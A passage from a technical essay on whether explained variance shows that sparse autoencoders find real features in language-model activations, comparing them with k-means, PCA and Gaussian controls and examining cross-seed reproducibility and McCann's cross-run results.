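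A TopK SAE with k = 1 has slightly more freedom than k-means, because its latent can take any positive value. For example, if the mean is zero and the nearest centroid to x = (3, 1) is (2, 0), k-means has a squared error of 2, but stretching the centroid to (3, 0) reduces the error to 1. Heimersheim's code includes this variant, which subtracts the mean, scales each centroid to unit length, picks the one with the largest dot product with the centered input, and multiplies it by that dot product. With the same centroids, this variant can never do worse than k-means, and he found that it did slightly better.

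*SplInterp* (2025) derives the mathematical relation between SAEs and k-means and illustrates it with 100 points in the plane, drawn from three clusters. TopK SAEs had a lower squared error than k-means, but a higher squared error than k-means with a separate principal component for each cluster. With one active latent, an SAE can only reconstruct points along a line that starts at its bias b, whereas k-means with principal components can fit a line to each cluster along the cluster's longest direction.

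### The experiment and its corrected result

Heimersheim ran the small language model Pythia-70M on 128-token passages of web text and collected its 512-dimensional activations after layers 3 and 4. He fitted 4,096 or 16,384 centroids to either 100,000 or a million activations. He chose these numbers of centroids to match the sizes of the SAEs that SAEBench had released for this model.

His script scores the centroids on 100,000 activations held out from the fitting. Held-out data is needed because 16,384 centroids fitted to 100,000 activations have only about six activations each, so each centroid partly reflects the particular activations it was fitted to. However, the script shuffles all tokens before splitting them, so the held-out tokens come from the same passages as the tokens used for fitting, which may slightly favour clustering.

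He also tried a hybrid that keeps the first few principal components and then adds one scaled centroid to approximate the remainder. With m components, the hybrid has m + 1 active latents. The table gives the corrected EVs for centroids fitted to a million activations, with the components counted as part of the dictionary.

| Layer | Dictionary size | K-means alone | With 20 components | With 100 components | With 200 components |
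|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 0.857 | 0.898 | 0.941 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 16,384 | 0.874 | 0.912 | 0.950 | 0.970 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 0.720 | 0.779 | 0.860 | 0.914 |
| 4 | 16,384 | 0.751 | 0.805 | 0.877 | 0.925 |

K-means alone explained 72% to 87% of the variance. Heimersheim judged this comparable to vanilla SAEs, the older kind with an L1 penalty, but lower than stronger SAEs, which often exceed 90%. The hybrid did about as well as the vanilla SAEs.

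The tie with vanilla SAEs is less informative than it seems, since he suspected that the SAEs in this suite were weak. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged in their launch post that their standard SAEs had many dead latents, which never activate. The L1 penalty also shrinks latent activations, which lowers EV regardless of the data.

The result undermines the inference from high EV to sums of features, because k-means puts each activation into exactly one category and still explains most of the variance. But it doesn't show that the activations aren't sums of features. Suppose each activation is the sum of one direction from a group of 100 and one from a second group of 100. There are 10,000 possible sums, so 10,000 centroids can store them all and reach an EV of 1. An SAE can do the same with only 200 latents and an L0 of 2. A third group of 100 raises the number of sums to a million. If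 the groups have equal variance, 10,000 centroids that match the first two groups exactly and average over the third have an EV of 2/3. K-means scores in the range that Heimersheim found are thus compatible with both single categories and sums of features. He concluded that the corrected result is not evidence for or against SAEs.

He looked at the clusters informally and found that they tended to contain related words or contexts, much as SAE latents do. An interpretable dictionary therefore can't settle the question either.

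### Two errors in the first version

The first version of the post reported that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance and that only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched it. The hybrid appeared to beat the SAEs at most values of L0.

Josh Engels, another interpretability researcher, tried to reproduce this on Pythia and got only 60%. He noticed that Heimersheim had not subtracted the mean when computing the total variance. Engels's score rose to 72% when he used Heimersheim's formula. Subtracting the mean lowered Heimersheim's k-means scores by 3 to 8 percentage points.

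The other error was comparing scores computed with different formulas. Heimersheim computed the k-means scores as a ratio of averages, but he took the SAE scores from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE results, where the score was an average of per-activation ratios. Engels pointed out the difference, and both he and Adam Karvonen, the first author of SAEBench, suggested loading the centroids into SAEBench's code as if they were an SAE. Heimersheim called the missing mean a minor error and the formula mismatch a major one. Subtracting the mean did not change the results much, but once he scored everything with the same formula, the better SAEs scored higher than clustering.

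Engels's 60% is still well below the lowest corrected score, and neither researcher explained the remaining gap. So the corrected range is one researcher's result on two layers of one model, from what he described as a weekend experiment.

Engels also ran the comparison on GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Clustering with 3,072 centroids explained about 87% of the variance, and an SAE with k = 32 explained about 95%. He advised treating these numbers with caution. As in the corrected Pythia result, clustering explained most of the variance and a good SAE explained more. The SAE's error was substantially lower, with about 5% of the variance unexplained, compared with about 13% for clustering.

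However, the SAE can also use far more bits to describe each activation. Naming one of 3,072 centroids takes fewer than 12 bits. If the SAE had the same number of latents, choosing 32 of them would take about 250 bits, before counting their values. An earlier test by Engels on GPT-2 gives a fairer idea of the trade-off. In that test, a TopK SAE with k = 4 did about as well as k-means.

Engels also said that an SAE with low k should do at least as well as k-means, and that a failure to do so is suspicious. For k = 1 this is true of the best possible SAE, by the argument about scaled centroids. It is less clear for k = 20, because to imitate k-means the SAE would have to keep the other 19 latents near zero, which a one-pass encoder can't always do. An SAE that does worse than k-means may have trained badly or may have an inadequate encoder, and neither fault is much evidence about the activations.

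### The Gaussian control

Heimersheim recognised that 16,000 clusters might fill the space well enough to explain 90% of the variance in almost anything, and wrote that he should run a baseline on random Gaussian data. He then tentatively reported that clustering explained 70% to 85% of the variance in random data, but warned in the same comment that he had not checked the code and that readers should not trust the number. He added that the performance of SAEs would be unsurprising too if the number were right. He planned to check it the next day, but he reported no such check in the thread, and the script, which he last updated on 11 February 2025, contains no Gaussian control.

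He did not say what covariance the random data had, and almost everything depends on this. Naming one of 16,384 centroids takes 14 bits, or 14/512 of a bit per dimension. If the noise has the same variance in all 512 directions, rate-distortion theory limits the EV to

1 − 2^(−28/512) = 0.037

No choice of centroids can explain more than about 4% of the variance in such isotropic noise. Rescaling the centroids helps very little, since the bound of Fletcher and colleagues for k = 1 and 16,384 latents is about 5%. A score of 70% to 85% is therefore impossible on isotropic noise and must come from either very uneven noise or a mistake.

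The unevenness would have to be extreme. If all of the variance lay in d directions of equal variance, the limit would be 1 − 2^(−28/d). Reaching 70% would require d to be at most 16, and reaching 85% would require at most 10. Alternatively, a single direction could hold most of the variance. K-means could then use nearly all its centroids to cut that direction into fine slices, but PC1 would have to hold about 80% of the variance for k-means to explain 80%.

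A Gaussian matched to Pythia's activations might be this uneven. Heimersheim's logs give an upper bound on PC1's share of the variance at each layer, because the centroids in the hybrid only add to what the components explain. The hybrid with one component and a dictionary of 4,096 explained 86.0% of the variance at layer 3 and 72.5% at layer 4, so PC1 explains at most about that much at each layer. PC1 alone could therefore be enough for a matched Gaussian to score 80% at layer 3, but not at layer 4.

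A mistake could also produce a number in this range. If the random data had a nonzero mean and the code did not subtract it, as in the first version of the main experiment, even a constant guess would score well. For example, numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have an average square of 1/3 and a variance of 1/12, so guessing 1/2 everywhere gives an apparent EV of 0.75. Scoring the centroids on the data used to fit them would not produce such a high number by itself, because with six isotropic samples per centroid they would explain only about a sixth of the variance.

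Running test B on each layer's matched Gaussian, with k-means in place of the SAE, would settle this. A score close to the one on the real activations would mean that k-means had mostly been relying on the covariance, and that the activations need not be clustered. If the score were much lower, the activations would have clusters, outliers or other structure that helps k-means. Without this control, the tentative 70% to 85% should not be taken as evidence for or against clustering.

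### Principal components as a baseline

PCA is the natural baseline for reconstruction without sparsity. *Position* (2025) notes that PCA minimises the reconstruction error if the encoder and decoder are both linear. No other method that keeps the same m directions for every input can have a higher EV than PCA with m components.

SAEBench includes a PCA baseline, but it is not useful for comparing EV at low L0. Karvonen and colleagues fit PCA on 200 million activations and treat every principal component as a latent. The baseline reconstructs activations perfectly only because its L0 is roughly the number of dimensions, far above that of a typical SAE.

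The baseline is more informative about the latents themselves. Karvonen and colleagues found that a language model could describe SAE latents more accurately than principal components. SAEs were also better than PCA at detecting labelled concepts from a few latents, and their lead grew as the number of latents rose from one to five. According to Chanin's audit, both metrics are noisier than the field had assumed, but they give some reason unrelated to EV to prefer an SAE.

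For a fair comparison of EV, PCA should keep as many components as the SAE has active latents. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this comparison on two sets of vectors that describe pixels of the Earth's surface. The SAEs explained more variance than PCA at every L0. On Tessera, one of the two sets, SAEs with an L0 of 16 explained 91.6% of the variance, while PCA explained about half.

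Beating PCA is a weaker result than beating a matched Gaussian in test B. An SAE can choose different directions for each input, which PCA cannot. The ceilings for isotropic noise show that this advantage can be large even when there is no structure to find. Without a further control, the large lead over PCA on Tessera is therefore not evidence of sparse features.

### Replies about loss and model size

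Heimersheim himself cautioned against making too much of the comparison, because the model's loss when reconstructions replace its activations matters more than EV. SAEs might do much better than clustering on that test.

K-means seems likely to be vulnerable to a test of next-token loss, because it replaces every activation in a cluster with the same vector and the later layers then receive none of the differences between them. If those differences have little variance but determine the next token, k-means could have a high EV and a poor loss. An SAE with dozens of active latents can preserve some of them. Heimersheim's code gives the clusterings the same interface as SAEBench's SAEs, so measuring the loss would take little further work, but the script computes only the fraction of variance unexplained.

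Another commenter doubted that clustering would work as well on larger models. In small models, the commenter suggested, many features concern individual tokens, so a single cluster can describe an activation fairly well. An activation in a larger model may belong to several clusters at once. The number of combinations would then quickly exceed any feasible number of centroids, as in the example with three groups of directions, and the advantage of SAEs over clustering should grow. The GPT-2 result is weak evidence on this question, because GPT-2 is also a small model. Repeating the comparison across a family of models, with the number of centroids and L0 held fixed, would test it directly.

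## Two autoencoders trained on the same activations

K-means and SAEs can reach similar EVs with very different dictionaries. So can two SAEs that differ only in SAE seed, the random start of the autoencoder, even when the model, the data and every training setting are identical. If a high EV meant that an SAE had found the model's own list of directions, two SAEs with equally high EVs should have found the same list. ("Cross-seed" can also refer to applying an SAE to a model with a different model seed, which is a separate test.)

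### Pairing up the latents

Shuffling an SAE's latents leaves every reconstruction unchanged, so comparing the latents of two SAEs requires pairing them up first. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions after scaling both to unit length. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and 0.7 for directions about 46 degrees apart.

The simplest rule pairs each latent with its nearest counterpart in the other autoencoder, but several latents may then have the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. Suppose latent A1 in one autoencoder has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with B1 and B2 in the other, while A2 has cosines of 0.8 and 0.1. Both A1 and A2 are nearest to B1, but the algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because this totals 1.6 and the other one-to-one pairing totals 1.0.

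In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) run the algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They count a latent as shared if both runs give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. According to an earlier post by EleutherAI, their research group, this threshold excludes over 99% of the latents for which the two pairings disagree. Pairing each latent with its nearest counterpart instead gives almost the same fraction of shared latents.

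The cosine expected by chance depends on the number of dimensions. In 768 dimensions, a random direction's best match among 16,384 others has an absolute cosine of about 0.15, so 0.7 is far above chance. In eight dimensions, the best match among 16 directions averages about 0.68.

### How much two runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feed-forward block in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Two of these SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. On Pythia, the overlap fell with a larger dictionary or a larger k, and rose with longer training. Increasing the dictionary size or k normally raises EV, so changes that improve EV can make the dictionary less reproducible.

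Even across nine SAEs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Some of these were easy to interpret. For example, one latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in another SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to something unrelated.

Paulo and Belrose compare dictionaries rather than reconstruction scores, but other studies indicate that EV depends little on the SAE seed. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), the fraction of variance explained on Qwen3-8B matched to within 0.0002 across three SAE seeds, and the EV of the SAEs that Li trained on an image encoder agreed to three decimals. If the latents of SAEs like these differ as much as those of the Llama SAEs do, EV can't help us decide which SAE to trust.

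### Why EV leaves the dictionary open

The earlier example of three tight clusters and their matched Gaussian shows why. The Gaussian is circular, so rotating the SAE's three directions, which are 120 degrees apart, by 60 degrees leaves the EV at 0.707. But no new direction has a cosine above 0.5 with any old one, so the two dictionaries share no directions at the 0.7 threshold.

Structure in the data can remove this freedom. On the clusters themselves, the original dictionary has an EV close to 1, while the turned one has an EV of 0.25. EV can therefore distinguish dictionaries when one fits the data much better than the others, but not when many fit equally well.

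*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that, as the data grow, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data approaches the same directions as one trained on all of it, provided that training finds a best solution and that every best solution has the same directions up to order. The circular Gaussian violates the second condition.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, give conditions under which TopK SAEs do have a unique solution. The central one, the spark condition, requires that different sets of k-sparse latent values give different reconstructions. The SAE must also reconstruct with almost no error, and the data must include a sufficiently varied set of sparse combinations. The theorem uses k · C(M, k)² combinations for a dictionary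 of M latents, which is about 10^133 for k = 20 and M = 16,384. Far fewer may be enough, but the theorem can't guarantee that two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens will agree. Song and colleagues therefore treat agreement on real activations as an empirical finding.

EV can also be insensitive to a latent because the latent contributes little. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a latent of one SAE had a decoder match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in about 75% of the others. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Even when they switched off four times as many unstable latents to compensate for the lower frequency,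 EV fell far less than when they switched off the stable ones. An SAE can therefore get many rare latents "wrong" with almost no drop in EV.

### Reconstruction settles before the dictionary

EV also converges faster than the dictionary. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on the 128-dimensional activations of a small transformer that performs arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The average cosine between each decoder direction and its nearest counterpart in another run kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random dictionaries. Stopping training when the loss flattened would give a dictionary that another SAE seed would not reproduce.

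High agreement early in training can be misleading too. When Liu restarted dead latents during training, the average cosine jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 but later fell below that of SAEs trained without restarts. Liu attributes the spike to the training procedure rather than to learned structure. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when computing power is limited, reconstruction can look converged while the similarity of decoder directions is still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training raised that similarity, but agreement on when the latents fire lagged behind.

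Ghosh and colleagues found the same gap by varying the amount of data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the TopK limit to a whole batch rather than to each input, the proportion of latents shared with the reference rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's at 25 million activations.

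Two details affect how much this result shows. They measure reconstruction by loss recovered, on which most SAEs score near 1. Also, two of the three matched pairs they print as examples have the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights. If so, independent runs would probably agree even less.

### Sparsity, architecture and agreement

Gerasimov and colleagues also report both EV and stability for several kinds of SAE, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 with 16,384 latents. JumpReLU SAEs have a learned threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

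| SAE type | L0 | EV | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The TopK SAE with k = 80 and the JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 93 have the same EV, but the TopK SAE has three times as many unstable latents. Among TopK SAEs, higher EV goes with lower stability. Longer training improves stability, but about 8% of latents in the main TopK setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

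Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking. On Pythia-160M, their TopK SAEs had an average matched cosine of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for ReLU SAEs. Dead latents probably explain much of the difference between the studies. Song and colleagues average over the whole dictionary, and their ReLU SAEs had many latents that never or hardly ever fired, so there is little reason to expect those latents' directions to match. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss term that gives dead latents a training signal. The L0 values also differ, because Song and colleagues chose the sparsity setting with the highest agreement for each architecture. Their result shows that a TopK SAE can be fairly reproducible, but an average cosine of 0.82 does not mean that 82% of the latents are shared.

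Their synthetic experiments help explain when two SAEs can agree. With 16 true directions in eight dimensions and a dictionary of the right size, TopK SAEs matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97. ReLU SAEs reached 0.63, which is close to what random directions would give in so small a space. When the dictionary had 160 latents for 80 true directions, SAEs matched the true directions at 0.95 but one another at only 0.77. The 0.95 covers only the 80 best-matching latents, while the 0.77 covers all 160, so most of the disagreement may be in the extra latents. Two runs can therefore disagree even though both have found every true direction.

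Song and colleagues suggest using agreement to choose k, which EV can't do because it generally keeps rising with k. In their synthetic data, recovery of the true directions was best when k equalled the true number of active features. On real activations, the best k was 80 for Gemma 2 2B and 20 for Pythia-160M. Since 20 was the smallest value they tried, the best k for Pythia-160M may be even lower.

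Shrinking the dictionary can raise agreement. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, and the fraction of live latents shared between runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. But only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents stayed live at k = 40, so the number of shared latents rose proportionally much less, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features.

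To improve stability, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained a new SAE from them. It had nearly the same EV as an ordinary SAE and far fewer unstable latents. They therefore claim that stability and EV need not trade off. The claim applies to dictionaries assembled from several finished SAEs, and they do not claim that a single training run could do as well.

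### Different bases for the same subspace

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses. The runs may, however, disagree less than matching suggests. Two pairs of perpendicular axes in a plane can describe every point in it equally well, even if no axis in one pair lies close to an axis in the other. If unstable latents are like this, they span the same subspace in each SAE and differ only in the basis.

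Gerasimov and colleagues provide evidence for this view. They found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents fit the unstable latents of other SAEs nearly as well as those SAEs' own main directions did. However, by their measure of effective dimension, the unstable latents fill about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable latents. A random subspace of 500 dimensions contains, on average, 65% of a direction's squared length, so some overlap is inevitable.

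The covariance of the activations could also account for part of the overlap. SAEs put more of their latents in high-variance directions, which are the same for every seed. Two SAEs trained on the matched Gaussian might also have reproducible subspaces, and perhaps some shared latents along the largest principal components. Training such a pair and matching their latents in the same way would show how much of the agreement between SAEs on real activations comes from the covariance alone.

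A synthetic experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues shows how a shared subspace can hide a failure to find the right features. They built activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. For the remaining 20, the SAEs found the plane but not the individual directions, and a latent in the plane from one run had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another. The runs' different bases for the plane were not equally correct, since the activations were built from 20 particular directions.

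The researchers partly recovered those directions by subtracting the contribution of the other 80 and clustering what was left, so the data did contain information about them. They then put the recovered directions into the dictionary, held them fixed and retrained the encoder. The new dictionary was closer to the truth, but its EV was no higher.

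## One model's autoencoder applied to another training run

Training a model with a new seed changes its activations, whereas training an SAE with a new seed changes only the dictionary. An SAE applied to another model training run therefore has to reconstruct vectors unlike those it trained on. McCann scored SAEs this way on two kinds of transformer and, for the smaller one, also scored them on a matched Gaussian. The smaller model's SAEs reconstructed activations from their own run almost perfectly and the Gaussian samples nearly as well, but they did worse than a constant guess on activations from other runs.

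### The models and their seeds

The smaller model is a toy with 104,448 parameters, two layers and 64-dimensional activations. It reads strings of three types of brackets and predicts, at every position, the type of the current token, the number of brackets still open (up to 8), and whether the string has been valid so far. McCann chose it because it is small enough to inspect weight by weight.

The main comparison uses five runs, with model seeds 0 to 4. Seed 0 trained from scratch. The other four received its trained input and output weights, which stayed frozen while the layers in between trained from their own random starts. All five runs therefore use the same input representation for each token and the same output directions, but can differ in the layers between. A second group of five runs shared no weights.

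The larger model is Pythia-70M, with six layers and 512-dimensional activations. Its nine runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which kept the original model's data and hyperparameters but changed the initial weights and the composition of the batches. McCann applied SAEs trained on seed 1 to the other eight runs.

McCann describes runs of the same model as computing the same function. This is nearly true of the toy model, whose outputs differ very little between runs, but less true of Pythia. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how well the Pythia runs agreed on multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for full agreement, and found values of about 0.5 at the end of training. Small models guess on many of these questions, which lowers the agreement, but two Pythia runs may still differ in what they represent as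 well as in the coordinates they use to represent it.

### The autoencoders

The SAEs use ReLU with an L1 penalty and have 8 or 32 latents per dimension, which is 512 or 2,048 latents for the toy model. For Pythia, McCann reports results at 8 per dimension, or 4,096 latents.

For the toy model, McCann passed the same 1,024 strings through all five runs and scored the seed-0 SAE on the activations from each, so any difference in score comes from the models. For Pythia, McCann used activations from 256 sequences of 256 tokens for both training and evaluation. That is 65,536 activations per site, or 16 per latent, whereas Ghosh and colleagues used 500 million for their reference SAE. McCann does not mention a held-out portion, so the Pythia self-reconstruction scores may be somewhat too high.

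McCann reports neither L0 nor the weight of the L1 penalty. (In the paper, "L0" means layer 0.) McCann also gives no formula for EV, but treats a negative score as worse than predicting the mean, which is consistent with the ratio of averages.

### Three scores side by side

McCann gives most scores as ranges over sites, the points in the network at which an SAE reads the activations.

| Model and site | Latents per dimension | Self-reconstruction | Cross-seed application | Matched Gaussian |
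|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, input site, shared weights | 8 | Equal to cross-seed | Equal to self, to four decimals | Not reported |
| Toy, internal sites, shared weights | 8 | About 0.98 or higher | Negative at every site | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Toy, internal sites, shared weights | 32 | Not stated | As low as −6.56 | Not reported |
| Toy, no shared weights | Not stated | Not stated | −1.53 to −0.58 | Not reported |
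| Pythia-70M, seven sites | 8 | 0.907 in a related test at layer 3 | −2.11 to 0.75 | Not reported |

The toy's self-reconstruction scores appear only in a chart. The figure of 0.98 follows from McCann's statements that a rotation brings the cross-seed scores to 0.976–0.990 and that the SAE's score on its own run is their ceiling.

The five runs with shared weights have identical activations at the input site, so the agreement there only confirms that the scoring works. The failure begins once each run's own layers have contributed to the activations. It also occurs in the runs without shared weights, so it doesn't depend on sharing.

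For Pythia, McCann claims more in the introduction than the detailed results support. The introduction reports negative cross-seed EV at every internal site of both models, but the results section reports a mean as high as 0.75 at one site and negative scores only from the output of layer 2 onward. McCann counts layers from 0, so the positive score can only be at the input or at the output of layer 0 or 1.

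McCann also applied SAEs across checkpoints of a single run. On the toy model, moving an SAE from step 30,000 to step 58,000 left EV between 0.90 and 0.95. On layer 3 of Pythia, moving one from step 3,000 to step 143,000 lowered EV from 0.907 to −0.86. The early Pythia checkpoint falls between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when representations shift most by the measure of van der Wal and colleagues. McCann warns that the Pythia result is a single data point, but it shows that an SAE can fail on another checkpoint of the same run.

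### What "Gaussian noise reconstructs the activations" can mean

In the paper, McCann writes only that the Gaussian baseline "gives EV in" the range 0.94 to 0.98. In a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann writes that a Gaussian with the right mean and covariance "reconstructs the activations" with that EV, and therefore better than the sibling models do.

This can't be literally true, because the noise vectors themselves, used as reconstructions, would have an EV of −1. An SAE must therefore have come between the noise and the score, and there are three ways this could have happened:

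- McCann ran the seed-0 SAE on Gaussian samples and measured how well it reconstructed them. This is test A.
- McCann trained a new SAE on Gaussian samples and scored it on Gaussian samples. This is test B.
- McCann trained a new SAE on Gaussian samples and scored it on real activations. This is closest to the wording of the post.

Neither the paper nor the post describes the procedure, so identifying the test that produced the Gaussian figure would require checking the code McCann released. Test A seems most likely, because the figure appears in a passage about feeding different inputs to the seed-0 SAE and McCann never describes training on noise.

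The three readings support somewhat different conclusions. Under test A, the trained SAE's score barely depends on anything in the activations beyond their mean and covariance. Under test B, the covariance is uneven enough, or the SAE permissive enough, that any data with that covariance would score 0.94 or more. Under the third reading, a dictionary fitted to featureless noise reconstructs real activations almost as well as one fitted to those activations. On every reading, an SAE scores at least 0.94 when either its training data or its input has no structure beyond a mean and a covariance.

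High scores on the toy's Gaussian are not very surprising. Only nine of the 40 tokens in its vocabulary have a meaning, and the code for position takes up six dimensions, so the activations at the input site vary along at most 14 of the 64 directions. Later layers add more directions, but the variance probably remains very uneven across them. Even if the variance were equal in all directions, the bound of Fletcher and colleagues would allow an EV of 0.973 with 16 of 512 latents active.

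### A two-dimensional example

A two-dimensional example shows how an SAE can do well on noise and badly on a sibling model. In run A the activations have mean (3, 0) and variances 9 and 1, and in run B they have mean (0, 3) and variances 1 and 9. In both runs the two entries are uncorrelated and the total variance is 10. The SAE from run A keeps the first entry and replaces the second with 0, its mean in run A.

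On run A, the only error is the variance of the second entry, which is 1, so EV is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The matched Gaussian also gives 0.9 because this reconstruction is an affine map. On run B, the second entry has mean 3 and variance 9. Reconstructing it as 0 gives an average squared error of 3² + 9 = 18, so EV is 1 − 18/10 = −0.8.

The error of 18 comes from differences in the mean and the axes, which can be corrected separately. Shifting run B's activations so that their mean is (3, 0), applying the SAE, and shifting the result back corrects the mean. Rotating the activations by 90 degrees around their own mean corrects only the axes, since the mean stays at (0, 3). Rotating them around the origin instead, so that (x₁, x₂) becomes (x₂, −x₁), corrects both by moving the mean to (3, 0) and the large variance to the first entry.

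| Input to run A's SAE | Mean squared error | EV |
|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1 | 0.9 |
| Gaussian matched to run A | 1 | 0.9 |
| Run B | 18 | −0.8 |
| Gaussian matched to run B | 18 | −0.8 |
| Run B, mean corrected | 9 | 0.1 |
| Run B, axes corrected | 10 | 0.0 |
| Run B, rotated around the origin | 1 | 0.9 |

The score drops by 1.7, from 0.9 to −0.8. The wrong mean accounts for 0.9 of the drop and the wrong axes for 0.8. This SAE only deletes a coordinate, so it has no features in any interesting sense. Yet like McCann's SAEs, it scores high on its own run and on the matched Gaussian, and negative on the other run.

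The table also includes a control that McCann did not report, a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as run B's activations. If McCann's SAEs scored about as badly on that Gaussian as on run B, the mean and covariance would be enough to explain the cross-seed failure. If they scored much better on the Gaussian, some other property of run B's activations would have to contribute to the failure.

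### Why the scores fall so far below zero

An SAE's directions can fail to match another run's activations without pushing EV below 0. Suppose an SAE projects activations onto m fixed directions out of n, and the other run's activations have a random orientation. If the mean is correct, the SAE captures a fraction m/n of their variance on average, and its EV is never negative. EV falls below 0 only if the reconstruction has the wrong mean or is too large.

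The effect is easy to quantify when the SAE's output is unrelated to its input. If the output has total variance S, and its mean lies at a distance g from the mean of run B, then

EV = −(S + g²) / V

where V is the total variance of run B. An output with the right mean and the right amount of variance gives −1. The toy runs with no shared weights score between −1.53 and −0.58, which is roughly what one would expect from an SAE whose output has little to do with its input. A score of −6.56 requires S + g² to be more than six times V, so the output must be far too large, far from the right mean, or both.

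That lowest score comes from the point just after the first attention block. The activation there is the embedding, which all five runs share, plus the output of the run's own attention heads, so any difference between the runs at this site comes from the heads. In seed 0, one head counts bracket depth and has output weights with a norm of 30, compared with 6.5 for the head that matches bracket types. If the other runs have a similar head that writes in a different direction, it could shift the mean a lot. McCann does not give the means, so this explanation is a guess.

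A wrong mean also disturbs the encoder. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits the signal that reaches a latent into two parts. With w for the latent's encoder direction and μ for the mean activation,

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The first part, w · μ, is a fixed shift, and the second, w · (x − μ), varies with the input. If w is a random unit vector in d dimensions, the shift has variance ‖μ‖²/d across latents, and the varying part has variance ‖x − μ‖²/d across latents for any given input. An SAE can learn biases that offset the shift on its own run. On another run the shift changes by w · (μ_B − μ_A), and the biases no longer offset it. If the two means are as far apart as a typical activation is from its mean, this change is as large as the varying part. Some latents then fire on nearly every token and others on almost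 none.

The larger dictionary could make this worse because it has four times as many latents and their directions overlap more. Latents that fire together by mistake then add the same component several times. McCann finds lower scores at 32 latents per dimension than at 8 but does not investigate the cause.

McCann attributes the cross-seed failure to rotation, and a fitted rotation restores most of the score. But McCann doesn't report a score with only the mean corrected. In the two-dimensional example, correcting the mean alone turned a negative EV positive, so a negative EV alone is not evidence that the axes differ.

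### What the three scores imply together

An SAE that copied the network's coordinates would score 1 on its own run, on any other run and on any noise. The cross-seed scores rule out such copying at the toy's internal sites and in the later layers of Pythia, so the SAEs there have adapted to something about their own run.

The SAE still scores well on the matched Gaussian, which has the same mean and axes as the original activations but none of their further structure. It does not score well on a sibling run, which, if McCann's account is right, keeps that structure, including any sparse features, but has a different mean and different axes. On the toy, then, most of the EV follows from the mean and covariance of the activations, and a self-reconstruction score of 0.98 is very weak evidence of sparse features.

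For the same reason, it isn't very surprising that the Gaussian beats the sibling models. A Gaussian matched to run A lies in the same place as run A's activations and is stretched along the same directions, while the sibling's activations lie elsewhere. The comparison does not show that a run has more in common with noise than with another run of the same model.

"Most of the score" is also a weaker claim than it may sound, because when scores are this close to 1, a small difference in score can be a large relative difference in error. The SAE leaves at most about 2.4% of the variance unexplained on its own run, and between 2% and 6% on the Gaussian. These are only ranges, so we can't compare the two errors site by site. The error on real activations might equal the error on the Gaussian at some sites and be several times smaller at others. If a site had 1% error on real activations and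 6% on the Gaussian, the activations there would have a good deal of structure beyond their covariance, and the SAE would be using it.

### What a missing L0 can hide

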